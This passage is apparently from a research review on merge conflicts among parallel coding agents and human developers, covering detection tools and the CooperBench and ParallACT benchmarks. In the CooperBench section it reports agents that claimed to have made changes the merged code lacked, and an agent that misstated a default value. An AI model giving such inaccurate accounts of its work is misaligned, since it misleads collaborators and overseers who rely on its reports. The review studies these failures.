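Comparing everything that changed on each branch since the common base works far better, and caught 94.9% of the conflicts in repositories set aside for testing. But there is little reason to predict a textual conflict when Git can just try the merge, which took a median of 0.02 seconds on the researchers' computer. They recommend checking every pair of branches this way and saving prediction for slower checks, such as long test suites.

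Neither the 79 out of 167 figure nor the sample's overall conflict rate can be applied to agent pull requests in general. Xu and colleagues took one pair from each repository they used and included every repository where different agent products had overlapped. Pairs from different products therefore make up 16.1% of the sample but only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs. Taking one pair per repository was a sensible way to keep a few busy projects from dominating the results, but it gives a repository with thousands of pairs the same weight as a repository with one. The 7.38% figure covers nearly all the pairs, but ten repositories account for about 91% of them, so it mostly describes those ten.

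### The cost of keeping pull requests apart

A project could also prevent overlaps by making some agents wait. Subramanian and colleagues estimated the effects of waiting by replaying 19,397 pull requests from 97 repositories under different rules about when each could start. They counted a collision whenever two pull requests that edited the same file were open at the same time, and measured how much longer the whole sequence took from start to finish.

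| Rule | Collisions removed (median) | Extra time (median) |
|---|---|---|
| One pull request at a time | 100% | 167.3% |
| Wait if a model predicts a shared file | 91.7% | 65.0% |
| Wait only if there really will be a shared file | 100% | 33.4% |

Strict serialization, the rule in the top row, makes the work take well over twice as long. The rule in the bottom row requires perfect knowledge of the future, so it shows the best that any prediction could achieve. The predictive gate falls in between. It can use only what is known when a pull request opens, such as its title and timing, and these are weak clues. Given one pair of pull requests that will share a file and one pair that won't, the model ranks the first pair as more likely to overlap about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gate is set cautiously to compensate, so it also delays many pull requests that would have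 done no harm.

The replay assumes that each pull request would have taken as long as it did and that the agents would have made the same edits after waiting. Neither assumption is certain. An agent that starts later sees newer code and may make different edits, which is part of the reason for making it wait. The gate also targets shared files, so it would not stop conflicts that come from branch history, and it would delay many pairs of pull requests that Git could have merged automatically.

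### Changes that merge cleanly and fail together

A semantic conflict is a failure in which changes work separately and merge without complaint but break when combined. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example about a shop's prices. The program keeps prices in a database and reads them from there each time. Agent A wants to make this faster, so it adds a cache, a store of prices that the program has already looked up:

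```python
cached = {}

def get_price(item):
    if item not in cached:
        cached[item] = database[item]
    return cached[item]

def update_price(item, price):
    database[item] = price
    cached.pop(item, None)   # remove the old price from the cache
```

Agent A has been careful. Whenever `update_price` changes a price, it also removes the old one from the cache. Meanwhile agent B, which cannot see any of this, adds a function for changing many prices at once:

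```python
def bulk_update(new_prices):
    database.update(new_prices)
```

This is correct in agent B's copy, where there is no cache. Git merges the two changes without a conflict. Then a customer looks at an item that costs 100, and the program stores that price in the cache. The shop uses `bulk_update` to reduce the price to 80. The next customer still sees 100, because `get_price` reads the old price from the cache instead of the database.

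After agent A's change, any code that changes a price must also clear it from the cache. Agent B broke this rule without knowing it existed. The fix is a line or two in `bulk_update`, but somebody has to notice the problem, and ordinary tests might not reveal it. If agent B's test sets a price with `bulk_update` and then reads it, the test passes on the merged code too, because the cache is still empty. The test fails only if it also reads the price before the update, and agent B had no particular reason to write it that way.

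Other semantic conflicts are easier to find because they produce an error message that points to the cause, whereas the shop's program just shows the wrong price. Suppose one agent adds a required argument to a function while another adds a call without that argument. In a language such as Java, the merged program will not compile, which researchers often call a build conflict. In Python, the program starts normally but fails when it reaches the call.

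### Measuring semantic conflicts between agents

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE to measure how often this happens. For two patches, or sets of changes, A and B, they run a collection of tests on the code with only A, with only B, and with both. If *F*<sub>A</sub>, *F*<sub>B</sub> and *F*<sub>AB</sub> are the sets of tests that fail each time, the interference count is

Δ = |*F*<sub>AB</sub> \ (*F*<sub>A</sub> ∪ *F*<sub>B</sub>)|,

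the number of tests that fail with both patches but pass with either one alone. A count of 3 need not mean three defects, because several tests can fail for the same reason.

The comparison works only if all three runs use the same tests. Suppose patch B on its own breaks one of the tests for agent A's task. If the researchers run only B's tests on patch B, they won't see the failure until they run both sets of tests on the merged code, and they will wrongly blame the combination. They made this mistake in their initial procedure, which also let agents edit the test files and so made the runs harder to compare. A team trying to find out which of two agents broke its program could easily misplace the blame in the same way.

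After correcting the procedure, the researchers applied it to Django, a Python web framework. They chose pairs of pull requests that had edited a common file, and kept the 417 pairs in which both human-written changes worked from a shared starting point and merged without a textual conflict. Agents then did each pair's two tasks separately, in two software setups, for a total of 834 runs. Only one run showed interference, and a single test failed in it.

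For a different set of tasks, the researchers deliberately made incompatible changes to 12 small Django functions. Each scripted change renamed a function, added a required argument or altered the kind of value it returned. Meanwhile, an agent running GPT-5.5 wrote new code that used the old version. In one task, the script renamed `phone2numeric`, which turns the letters in a phone number into digits, while the agent wrote a function that called it by its old name. The agent's code worked alone and failed after the merge in 105 of 108 runs.

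When the researchers repeated the 108 runs and sent the agent a short message describing the other change, 89 succeeded. Most of the remaining failures came from required arguments, where the agent sometimes edited the original function as well as calling it, which caused a textual conflict. A program wrote these messages from the finished change, so they were complete and accurate. Two agents working at the same time could at best describe their plans or half-finished code, and Xia and colleagues did not test messages of that kind.

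Neither 1 in 834 nor 105 in 108 is an estimate of how often semantic conflicts happen in everyday work. The Django pairs come from pull requests that people had reviewed and merged. If two of them had been incompatible, somebody would probably have noticed and changed one, and the task descriptions would reflect the changed version. The constructed tasks have the opposite bias, because the scripted change breaks almost any code that uses the old function, and an agent that cannot see the change has hardly any way to succeed. These tasks show that the failure occurs in real code and that information about the change can prevent it, but the researchers chose how often it would occur.

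Another reason to be careful with the low figure is that the interference formula, read literally, leaves out the price-cache example. A test that reads a price, calls `bulk_update` and reads the price again fails with agent A's patch alone, because `bulk_update` does not exist there. The test is therefore in *F*<sub>A</sub>, which the formula excludes. The formula also excludes any other test of a new feature, because the test fails on the patch that lacks the feature. If the researchers applied the formula as written to the Django pairs, they counted only damage to things that worked before either change. In the constructed tasks, they counted a failure whenever the agent's new code passed alone and failed after the merge, which seems closer to what a developer would want to know.

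A better estimate would need records of what parallel agents produced before anyone reviewed or repaired it. The pull requests on GitHub provide only part of this, since they usually omit versions that an agent or its developer abandoned.

### Detecting semantic conflicts automatically

The usual way to look for semantic conflicts is to run the project's tests on the merged code, which some projects do automatically in a merge queue before admitting a change. This finds only the conflicts that the tests cover, so researchers have tried to create tests for each merge.

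Da Silva, Borba and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests*, describe a tool for Java called SAM. They illustrate it with a case based on jsoup, a real Java project. A function for cleaning up text removed extra spaces twice, once directly and once inside another function that it called. Two developers noticed this, and each deleted one of the two calls. Their edits were several lines apart, so Git merged them, and the merged program did not remove extra spaces at all. SAM handles such a merge as follows:

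1. It builds four versions of the program: the common base, each developer's version and the merged version.
2. It runs test generators, programs that call the changed code with various inputs and turn the results into tests.
3. It runs every test on all four versions.
4. It reports a conflict if the results fit certain patterns. One is a test that passes on the base and on both developers' versions but fails on the merged one. Another is a test that passes on one developer's version but fails on both the base and the merged version, which suggests that the merge has lost that developer's change.

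A test with extra spaces in its input fits the pattern in jsoup's case, since only the merged program leaves them in.

Static analysis looks for conflicts without running the program. It traces how values move through the merged code and raises an alarm when one developer's edit can affect the other's. Lira, Borba and colleagues (2025), in *RefFilter*, define what such a tool is looking for. Let *V*<sub>B</sub>, *V*<sub>L</sub>, *V*<sub>R</sub> and *V*<sub>M</sub> be the value of some variable after running the base, the two developers' versions and the merged version from the same starting conditions. The changes interfere if any of these holds:

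- The base and the two developers' versions all give different values.
- One developer changed the value and the merge did not preserve the result, for example *V*<sub>L</sub> ≠ *V*<sub>B</sub> and *V*<sub>L</sub> ≠ *V*<sub>M</sub>.
- Neither developer changed the value but the merge did, so *V*<sub>B</sub> = *V*<sub>L</sub> = *V*<sub>R</sub> and *V*<sub>M</sub> ≠ *V*<sub>B</sub>.

The jsoup case satisfies the last condition. Each developer's version still produced clean text, and the merged one did not.

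A static tool cannot compute these values for every possible run, so it estimates them from the structure of the code. This produces many false alarms, often because one developer has only reorganised some code without changing what it does. The tool by Lira and colleagues drops an alarm if all of one developer's edits involved in it were reorganisations of this kind.

| Method | Real conflicts found | False alarms |
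|---|---|---|
| SAM, with generated tests | 9 of 28 | A few |
| Static analysis | 15 of 28 | 32 |
| Static analysis with the filter | 14 of 28 | 22 |

Static analysis found more of the conflicts, but even with the filter, 22 of its 36 alarms were false. Generated tests gave few false alarms but missed two thirds of the conflicts. Attempts to reduce both kinds of error have mostly reduced one and increased the other. *The Effect of Pointer Analysis on Semantic Conflict Detection* (Lira and Santos, 2025) added a more precise way of working out which variables refer to the same data. This reduced false alarms, but the tool missed so many real conflicts that Lira and Santos considered the loss prohibitive.

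Language models might write better tests than the older generators. Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva (2025), in *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM*, tried this with Code Llama 70B on 79 merges, 29 of which had conflicts. Across all settings, the model's tests found five of the conflicts, including one that no other generator had found, and raised no false alarms. But at most 12% of its tests compiled, and the full set of runs took more than five days. Current models write much better code than Code Llama, so these results are a poor guide to how well a coding agent could test a merge today.

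All these studies used merges of human work in Java, mostly merges in which both developers had edited the same function or variable. SAM examines only merges of this kind, so it would skip the price-cache merge, in which agent A changed `get_price` and `update_price` while agent B added a separate function. Checking every possible interaction would be slower and would probably raise more false alarms, but agents that divide work by file or function are likely to have the conflicts that SAM skips.

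Even a perfect tool of this kind would detect interference, meaning a change in behaviour, which is not always a mistake. In the conflict that only Code Llama found, for example, two developers had added different items to the same list. A test written for one version expected 23 items and failed on the other version, which had 21. The researchers count this as a conflict, but a merged list with everybody's additions may be what both developers wanted. Da Silva and colleagues point out that a tool can decide such cases only with information about what each change was supposed to do, which public repositories rarely contain. Agents may have a small advantage here, because each one starts from a written request that a checker could read alongside the code. However, the request will often leave out the relevant detail. Someone asking for a bulk update, for example, would not think to mention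 a cache that did not exist yet.

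## What studies of human developers found

Researchers have measured how often human programmers' concurrent changes conflicted, whether those changes led to defects, and whether showing programmers one another's unfinished work helped.

### Parallel changes and defects

One of the largest early studies, *Parallel Changes in Large-Scale Software Development* (Perry, Siy and Votta, 2001), examined the records of one subsystem of 5ESS, a telephone switching system made by Lucent Technologies. The records covered fifteen years, during which the number of developers varied between 50 and 200. They listed the date, developer, lines affected and work request for every change to a file. *Mining Change and Version Management Histories to Evaluate an Analysis Tool* (Shao, Khurshid and Perry, 2006) summarises the data and results.

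Developers made 12.5% of all changes within a day of a different developer changing the same file. Only 3% of the changes that different developers made within 24 hours of each other overlapped on the same lines. Developers worked on as many as 16 requests involving a single file at once.

Files with more parallel work also had more faults. For each file, the researchers measured the largest number of requests in progress on any one day. This number was associated with faults even after they controlled for the file's age, its size and how often it had changed (*p* < 0.0001). They call parallel change a significant cause of faults, which is a strong claim for an observational study. A file at the centre of a complicated system may have both many requests and many mistakes, and the three controls only partly account for this.

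According to Shao and Perry, the version-control system did not let developers edit separate copies of a file and merge them later, so each change built on the one before. The link with faults appeared even though the second developer could see the first one's latest saved code, but the second developer could not tell from that code what the first planned to do next.

Later work supports this. *ConE* (Maddila, Nagappan and colleagues, 2021) studied six large Microsoft repositories, each receiving at least 1,000 pull requests a month, and found that files edited in several pull requests at once were more likely to introduce bugs. *An Empirical Study of the Effect of File Editing Patterns* (Zhang, Khomh and colleagues, 2012) summarises the usual explanation, that developers who edit the same file for different purposes have limited awareness of each other's changes.

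### Conflicts in open-source projects

Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2011), in *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts*, studied the histories of nine open-source projects with 298 developers in total. Of the 3,562 merges in those histories, 16% had a textual conflict. The rate was 8% for the programming language Perl and 42% for MaNGOS, a server for online games.

The researchers could run the test suites of three of the projects, and for these they also checked whether each merged version built and passed its tests.

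| Project | Merges | Textual conflict | Build failure | Test failure | No problem found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | 1,362 | 227 | 2 | 53 | 1,080 |
| Perl | 185 | 14 | 7 | 51 | 113 |
| Voldemort, a storage system | 147 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 102 |
| Total | 1,694 | 266 | 24 | 109 | 1,295 |

Git's merge tool would have reported 266 of these 399 conflicts and missed the other 133, or one in three. The paper's table shows that 1,428 merges had no textual conflict, and 133 of those (9%) failed. The rate varied widely between projects, with about 5% of textually clean merges failing in the Git project and 34% in Perl. At one point the paper mistakenly describes the 399 conflicts as clean merges, which would mean that a third of clean merges failed.

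The 9% figure may be too high as an estimate of semantic conflicts, because Brun and colleagues counted every merged program that failed its tests, which would include failures caused by faults already in one of the branches. It could also be too low, because the tests cover only part of each program's behaviour.

One failure in Voldemort was traced to the combination of two branches. The branches differed by 63,413 lines, and nobody had edited one of them for 48 days. Git merged them without reporting a conflict, but the merge produced an invalid version of the settings file `cluster.xml`, and a test that had passed on both branches failed.

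*Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013) also measured how long textual conflicts took to resolve. The first estimates were a mean of 9.8 days and a median of 1.6 days. A revised method that worked backwards from each merge lowered the estimates to 3.2 and 0.7 days. Most conflicts were fairly short, but a few lasted for months, including one in MaNGOS that lasted 334 days.

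Many of these conflicts seem avoidable. In 93% of cases, the conflict followed a period when both developers had committed changes that would have merged cleanly. Of the pairs of branches that could have merged cleanly, 20% developed a conflict before anyone merged them. Brun and colleagues therefore argue for merging early. However, their figures leave out conflicts on branches that developers never merged, some of which people may have abandoned because the work had become too hard to combine.

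### Crystal

If a clean merge can turn into a conflict while nobody is looking, a program could keep looking. Brun and colleagues built one called Crystal, which runs in the background on a developer's computer. For each colleague the developer chooses to follow, it works like this:

1. Every ten minutes, Crystal checks whether either person has committed anything new.
2. If one repository already contains everything in the other, there is nothing to merge, and Crystal just shows who is ahead.
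3. If each has commits that the other lacks, Crystal copies one repository and tries to merge the other's commits into the copy.
4. If the merge works, it builds the program, and if the build works, it runs the tests.
5. It shows the result as a small icon, which is green if no merge is necessary, yellow if the merge would be automatic, and red if somebody would have to fix something.

Crystal's icon is hollow if the developer cannot act yet, for example because a colleague has not published the relevant commits. Crystal also identifies who wrote the conflicting code. Suppose Tom publishes a change that conflicts with George's, and Jeff then pulls Tom's change into his repository. George's work now conflicts with Jeff's, but George should talk to Tom because Tom wrote the change.

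Crystal leaves developers' working files completely separate but shows them the consequences of combining their work, so they don't have to follow each other's edits. A colleague can rewrite half a module without causing a warning, provided the result still merges and passes the tests. Crystal ignores uncommitted changes, so it doesn't warn developers about experiments a colleague soon discards, but its warnings about edits the colleague keeps come later.

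The evidence that Crystal helps people is limited. The researchers gave it to a few developers and used it themselves, and report that it prompted conversations between people whose changes conflicted and reminded them to fetch others' work before starting. They had not yet run a controlled user study. The main evidence for Crystal comes from the project histories, in which 19% of the 292,921 earlier merges that developers could have attempted would have had a textual conflict. Crystal could have warned developers about these conflicts, but the histories can't show what they would have done with the warning.

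### The Palantír experiments

Sarma, van der Hoek and Redmiles (2007) ran a controlled test of Palantír, a tool that showed developers which colleagues were changing which files, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Workspace Awareness in Software Configuration Management Systems*. The version they tested warned about two kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, two people edit the same file. In an indirect conflict, an edit to one file breaks a colleague's work in another, as when Ellen deletes a function from `Address.java` that Pete has just started calling from `CreditCard.java`. Palantír put a blue triangle on files with direct conflicts and a red one on files with indirect conflicts. For an indirect conflict, it also showed whether the other person had committed the change or still had it in a private workspace.

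In the first experiment, six computer science students each worked on a Java program of about 500 lines as part of a team of three. The other two team members were really the experimenters, who could therefore create the same conflicts at the same points for every student. The students had twelve tasks, eight of which led to conflicts, and could reach their teammates by instant message. Three students had Palantír and three did not. The results work out as follows:

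| | Without Palantír | With Palantír |
|---|---|---|
| Direct conflicts resolved | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Indirect conflicts resolved | 3 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Conflicts of either kind detected early | 1 of 24 | 17 of 24 |

Most of the improvement was in indirect conflicts. Without Palantír, the version-control system reported direct conflicts when students tried to save their work to the shared repository, but nothing reported indirect ones. The three indirect conflicts that these students resolved involved a file that also had a direct conflict. The direct conflict led them to update their copies, and they then discovered that the program no longer built.

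The students with Palantír contacted a teammate or took some other action every time they noticed a warning. On one task they were about three minutes slower than the other group, because they were discussing a change that a teammate had not finished. The other group left the conflict in the code.

Some warnings had no effect. One student missed a conflict because the icon for a compilation error covered the warning. Students also tended to ignore direct conflicts that arose after they had finished a task, since by convention the person who saves second has to resolve the conflict.

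Each group had three people, so one careful or careless student could change the percentages considerably. The experiment also ended before any integration testing, which might have revealed some of the conflicts that the students without Palantír had missed. In a second experiment in the same report, with different conditions for the comparison group, participants using Palantír again detected conflicts earlier and left fewer indirect conflicts unresolved. This makes the effect more likely to be real, but its size in a large project, where most warnings would concern harmless edits, is still unknown.

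### Choosing which overlaps to report

A student with eight planted conflicts can look into every warning. A developer at Microsoft, where thousands of pull requests may be open, can't. Maddila and colleagues designed ConE, short for Concurrent Edit Detector, to report only the overlaps that developers are likely to care about. It uses two signals:

- **Extent of overlap.** ConE measures how much of one pull request's set of files another open pull request also edits. Two pull requests that share four of their five files are probably related in a way that two sharing one file out of fifty are not.
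- **Rarely concurrently edited files.** In most projects there are a few files, such as lists of settings, that everybody edits all the time. An overlap there says little. An overlap in a file that people hardly ever edit at the same time is more surprising and more likely to matter.

Microsoft deployed ConE on 234 repositories. It assessed about 26,000 pull requests and made 775 recommendations, and developers rated 554 of them (71%) as useful. Over 90% of the 48 users interviewed intended to keep using it.

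ConE therefore flagged about 3 in every 100 pull requests, which probably explains much of its good reception. But a rating of "useful" doesn't mean that the changes would have conflicted, since a developer may be glad to hear about duplicated work or a colleague's plans. The ratings also cover only what ConE reported, so they don't show how many harmful combinations it missed. Because both signals depend on shared files, it would have missed the price cache and the bulk update if two developers had written them in separate files.

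Crystal gives few false alarms because it does the merge and runs the tests, but this takes a lot of computation when there are many branches to pair up. ConE only compares lists of files, so it can cover hundreds of repositories, but it can't determine whether anything would break.

### The cost of branches

Warnings make separation less risky, but separation also delays the sharing of changes. Bird and Zimmermann studied this delay in *Assessing the Value of Branches with What-If Analysis* (2012), using the development of Microsoft Windows. Teams there worked on their own branches, and changes had to pass through several branches to reach other teams. The developers they surveyed complained about how long this took.

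To find out which branches were worth having, Bird and Zimmermann calculated what would have happened without particular ones. Without a branch, its changes would have reached other teams sooner, but some would have conflicted with other changes. They estimated that removing the branches that caused long delays but prevented few conflicts would have saved 8.9 days per change on average, and added only one conflict for every 25 changes.

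This may have been a very good trade for those branches. But the researchers had picked them because they provided little isolation and delayed changes a lot, so the result is not evidence against branches in general. The calculation also assumes that the developers would have made the same edits. If they had received each other's changes nine days sooner, they would have written somewhat different code, which might have caused fewer conflicts or more.

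### Which findings apply to agents

In the Palantír study, warnings helped most with conflicts that the version-control system does not report. This result seems likely to carry over to agents, as long as they act on the warnings. Experiments on agents would need to test whether they do.

These durations don't carry over to agents, because a conflict that lasted 3.2 days in an open-source project reflects the pace of people who commit a few times a day and then stop work. The number of commits involved, a median of six, is probably a better guide, and an agent can make six commits in an hour. Crystal's ten-minute interval would be too long for many agents. Geng and Neubig's CAID runs on Commit0-Lite with Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 26 minutes on average, so Crystal would have checked only two or three times before the work was finished. Checking after every commit would suit agents better,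 though it would require many more merges and test runs.

Agents could also change how much work conflicts cause. Brun and colleagues want to catch conflicts early partly because developers gradually forget what they did and why. An agent may instead lose everything when its session ends, as Carlini's agents did, so the best time to warn it is before then. Afterward, it may be easier to discard the change and have a new agent redo the task on the current code, which few managers would ask of a person who had spent a week on it. If redoing tasks is easy, there is less reason to put great effort into preventing textual conflicts. This doesn't help with undetected conflicts, because nobody would know that a task needed redoing.

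Human developers differ from agents most in what they know about each other's work without any tool. They overhear conversations, attend the same meetings and remember who usually works on what. Even the students in the Palantír study who received no warnings could send messages, and some began asking teammates about their plans after running into a conflict. Studies of office teams therefore compare a little visibility with more, whereas a fully isolated agent has none. *A Theory of Branches as Goals and Virtual Teams*, another study of Windows, treats the people on a branch as a virtual team and predicts communication problems when two branches have similar goals but different people. Two agents on related tasks are nearly always in that position, unless a planner or a shared file passes information between them.

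Open-source developers are a closer comparison to agents because many of them never meet. In *A Conflict Detected Earlier is a Conflict Resolved Easier*, Sarma and van der Hoek (2004) point out that these developers have to rely on mailing lists, discussion groups and bug trackers, and that their changes still regularly interfere with each other. This suggests that written channels alone do not replace informal knowledge, even among people who want to cooperate. Agents' textual conflict rates of around 20% are not far from the 16% that Brun and colleagues found, but the samples are too different to show that agents coordinate about as well as people do.

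People also change their behaviour to avoid merging. In their review of earlier research, Brun and colleagues describe developers who avoided parallel work altogether, and others who rushed to publish first so that someone else would have to resolve the conflict. Conflict rates from human projects reflect these habits. An agent has no reason to avoid merging unless its instructions or training give it one, so it may neither hold back from risky overlaps nor rush its work to publish first.

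The link between parallel changes and faults is the hardest result to apply to agents. If the faults came from people not knowing about each other's plans, isolated agents should do worse. If they came mostly from difficult files that attracted a lot of work, agents would have the same trouble with those files even if they worked one at a time. The 5ESS records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. An experiment with agents could test this by giving the same tasks to agents working in sequence and in parallel, and repeating each run many times, which would have been too expensive with 200 telephone engineers.

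The delay that Bird and Zimmermann measured depends on how an organisation moves changes between teams, so faster programmers would not remove it. An agent may finish its branch in half an hour and then wait days for a person to review it. By then, other changes will have been merged into the main branch, and the agent's change may no longer merge cleanly.

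## Experiments on letting agents see or message each other

Palantír helped students because they acted on its warnings. Two benchmarks from 2026, CooperBench and ParallACT, test whether coding agents also act on information about each other. Both give each of two agents its own copy of a codebase and a different request, then merge the agents' code and check whether it meets both requests.

### CooperBench

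Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built *CooperBench* by writing sets of related features for 12 open-source libraries and pairing features within each set to make 652 tasks. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. Each set has a joint solution that passes every test, so the two features in a task are always compatible. But the researchers' own separate solutions conflict in 77.3% of tasks, so agents that ignore each other will often make conflicting changes.

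Each agent works in its own container and knows it has a partner. It can't see the partner's files, but it can send messages, which appear automatically in the partner's prompt at the next step. When both agents have finished, the evaluation merges their code with Git. If the result fails, it tries a merge that keeps both sides of every conflict, and then one that uses a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts. The task succeeds if any of these merges passes the tests for both features. For comparison, the researchers gave both features to a single agent.

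| Model | One agent | Two agents with messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks, little more than half as often as one agent doing the same work. The difference was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. It was smaller on the hardest tasks because a single agent rarely succeeded on those either.

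Khatua and colleagues also tried larger groups on 46 of the tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this decline would happen without any coordination problem if each extra agent brought an extra feature that also had to work. If two independent features both work 68.6% of the time, each works about 83% of the time, so three would all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The measured rates are well below that, which suggests that the agents interfered with each other more as their number grew. But the tasks came from only three sets of features and were clearly much easier than the rest of the benchmark.

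### Agreeing where to edit and what to build

Removing the message tool hardly changed the success rate. For GPT-5 it was 27.9% with or without messages, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 27.3% without them and 25.9% with them. Agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps on messages, and this did reduce textual conflicts. With Git's ordinary merge alone, GPT-5's success rate was 13.9% without messages and 20.4% with them. But keeping both sides of every conflict raised these rates to 26.7% and 26.6%, so the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that a very simple program could repair.

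In one failed task, two agents were extending a function in Jinja, a Python template library, that groups items by an attribute such as city. Agent 1 had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, off by default, and agent 2 had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages, more than 3,000 words in total, mostly about who would edit which of lines 1161 to 1230. To avoid a conflict, agent 2 added both options to its own copy, but it reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default, and neither agent noticed the mistake. According to Khatua and colleagues, one message containing the exact text `case_sensitive: bool = False` would have prevented the failure.

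The researchers call agreement about where to edit spatial coordination, and agreement about what to build semantic coordination. Their agents often divided up the lines but neglected to agree on what the code should do. This may be partly because the prompt told agents that they "must prevent any merge conflicts" and should divide files into separate line ranges, but gave no similar instruction about default values or data formats. Better instructions might have led to more useful conversations, although the researchers found that rewriting the prompt helped only slightly.

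To find out why coordination failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its plan and the other carried on as if the planned code would not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. For example, one said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code contained no such check. In the other 26%, the agents failed to exchange something they needed to know, for example when one asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer. These percentages depend on the researchers' judgement of a small sample.

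Isolation makes such failures hard to catch, because an agent that receives a false report can't see the code that would disprove it. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the relevant signature or change into the message, so that the partner has something to check. They also suspect, but did not test, that training makes models reluctant to rely on claims they can't verify, which is sensible with a deceptive user but unhelpful with an honest partner.

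### Newer runs of CooperBench

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are now old models. In May 2026, the CooperBench project (2026) published results for GPT-5.5 on nearly all of the benchmark's tasks.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal agents sharing code through Git | 329 of 645 (51%) | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 362 of 652 (56%) | 3 min 50 s |
| A lead agent and a second agent | 390 of 636 (61%) | 4 min 23 s |

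The single agent led the equal pair by five points, compared with twenty for GPT-5. But the newer pairs could fetch each other's code as well as send messages, so better models may not explain the smaller gap. A second report from the same month, CooperBench (2026), helps separate the two explanations on a subset of 50 tasks. GPT-5.5 pairs that could only send messages passed 27%, against 51% for one agent, 56% for pairs sharing code through Git and 62% for teams with a lead. These figures are uncertain by about 7 points, so they don't settle whether one agent or a Git pair is better. But even with a much stronger model, pairs that could only send messages still did far worse than a single agent.

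Sharing code also brought a new kind of failure. In 32% of the Git pairs in the full run, both agents submitted identical code. This is harmless if the code contains both features, but CooperBench describes agents that pulled each other's changes until both copies contained only one feature. A lead reduces this risk because one agent is responsible for producing a combined version. After the second agent finishes, the lead takes about two minutes to add that agent's change to its own and test the result. Teams with a lead still did worse without some of their shared tools. On the 50-task subset, they passed 31 of 50 tasks with all their tools, 20 of 48 without a shared task list, and 15 of 46 without a shared scratchpad.

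Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, report a much higher score for a pair, 79.1%. Relic lets agents turn past failures into rules that software enforces, such as a compulsory review of interface changes. But the score excludes 183 of the 652 tasks, which they judged to be broken. The single GPT-5.5 agent passed 362 tasks, and if none of those were among the excluded ones, it would score 77% on the remaining 469. In a direct comparison on 47 tasks with the same model, Relic passed 28 and a single agent passed 26. A pair can evidently match one agent, but a difference of two tasks is too small to show that it does better.

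### ParallACT's tasks and conditions

CooperBench's agents know they are partners, whereas Mediratta and colleagues built ParallACT for cases where two developers independently send agents to the same code. Its 155 tasks come from 11 open-source projects. Each task pairs a request from an existing benchmark with one that the researchers or a model wrote.

In the 85 contradictory tasks, both requests change the same code, and mechanically combining two correct solutions doesn't work. One task involves a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that checks whether a name is valid. Agent A must rewrite the check so that it gives the same answers in Python 2 and Python 3. Agent B must add an option for accepting names joined by dots, such as `foo.bar`. One function can easily do both, but agent A replaces the code that agent B extends. "Contradictory" is a slightly misleading name,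 since every task has a solution that satisfies both requests.

In the 70 complementary tasks, each request covers half of a change, and both halves are needed for it to work. For example, Vuls, a security scanner, needs to handle a new type of network switch. Agent A has to make it recognise the switch and produce an identifier, and agent B has to use that identifier to choose the matching software entries, so both agents have to use the same form of identifier. When two Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on this without knowing about each other, agent B wrote its own code for identifying the switch, which conflicted with agent A's.

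Mediratta and colleagues discarded any task that didn't fit one of these patterns, so their results measure how well agents cope when their tasks interact, but not how often that happens.

The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. The number in brackets is token use, weighted by approximate price, where tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A value of 1.00 is what one agent used when it had both requests.

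| Condition | What the agents had | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Both requests | 62% (1.00) | 86% (1.00) |
| Orchestrator | One agent with both requests, which had to delegate each to a subagent | 58% (1.58) | 77% (1.18) |
| Parallel, unaware | One request each | 16% (1.17) | 57% (1.14) |
| Parallel, aware | Also told that another agent was at work | 26% (1.14) | 60% (1.21) |
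| Messages, shared file | Could write and read messages at any time | 20% (1.42) | 63% (1.43) |
| Messages, Redis | The same, with an inbox each | 30% (1.61) | 69% (1.32) |
| Synchronized, shared file | Told to compare plans before starting and after significant changes | 22% (1.63) | 71% (1.43) |
| Synchronized, Redis | The same, with an inbox each | 32% (2.23) | 77% (1.39) |
| Messages and partner's request | Each agent could read both requests | 56% (2.74) | 83% (1.31) |
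| One hand-off | Agent B started from agent A's finished files | 54% (1.18) | 77% (1.12) |
| Four turns | A, B, A and B again, each continuing from the last | 50% (1.88) | 80% (1.49) |

On contradictory tasks, parallel agents that were unaware of each other did far worse than a single agent. Adding one hand-off recovered most of the loss and cost almost the same as parallel work. Both the loss and the recovery are statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), but the remaining gap between one hand-off and a single agent is not. Giving each agent a second turn cost 59% more than one hand-off and did not improve the results.

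Knowing about the other agent may not have helped, since the rise in success rate from 16% to 26% could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). Agents that exchanged messages through a shared file did no better than agents that were only aware of each other. Agents that synchronized through Redis did significantly better than agents unaware of each other (*p* = 0.04), but the difference was eight successes in 50 tasks, and the researchers made enough comparisons for one such result to arise by chance. Synchronizing through Redis also used nearly twice as many tokens.

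There were fewer complementary tasks, so it is harder to draw conclusions from them. The difference between one agent and unaware parallel agents is significant (*p* = 0.02), but even the rise from 57% to 77% after a hand-off is not (*p* = 0.065).

In another condition, parallel agents could run the benchmark's tests for their own request while they worked, but this did not solve the problem. On contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed the tests for its own request 98% of the time, but the combined code passed both sets only 38% of the time. A single agent with both requests and both sets of tests succeeded on 98% of these tasks.

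### Why agreeing on a design was not enough

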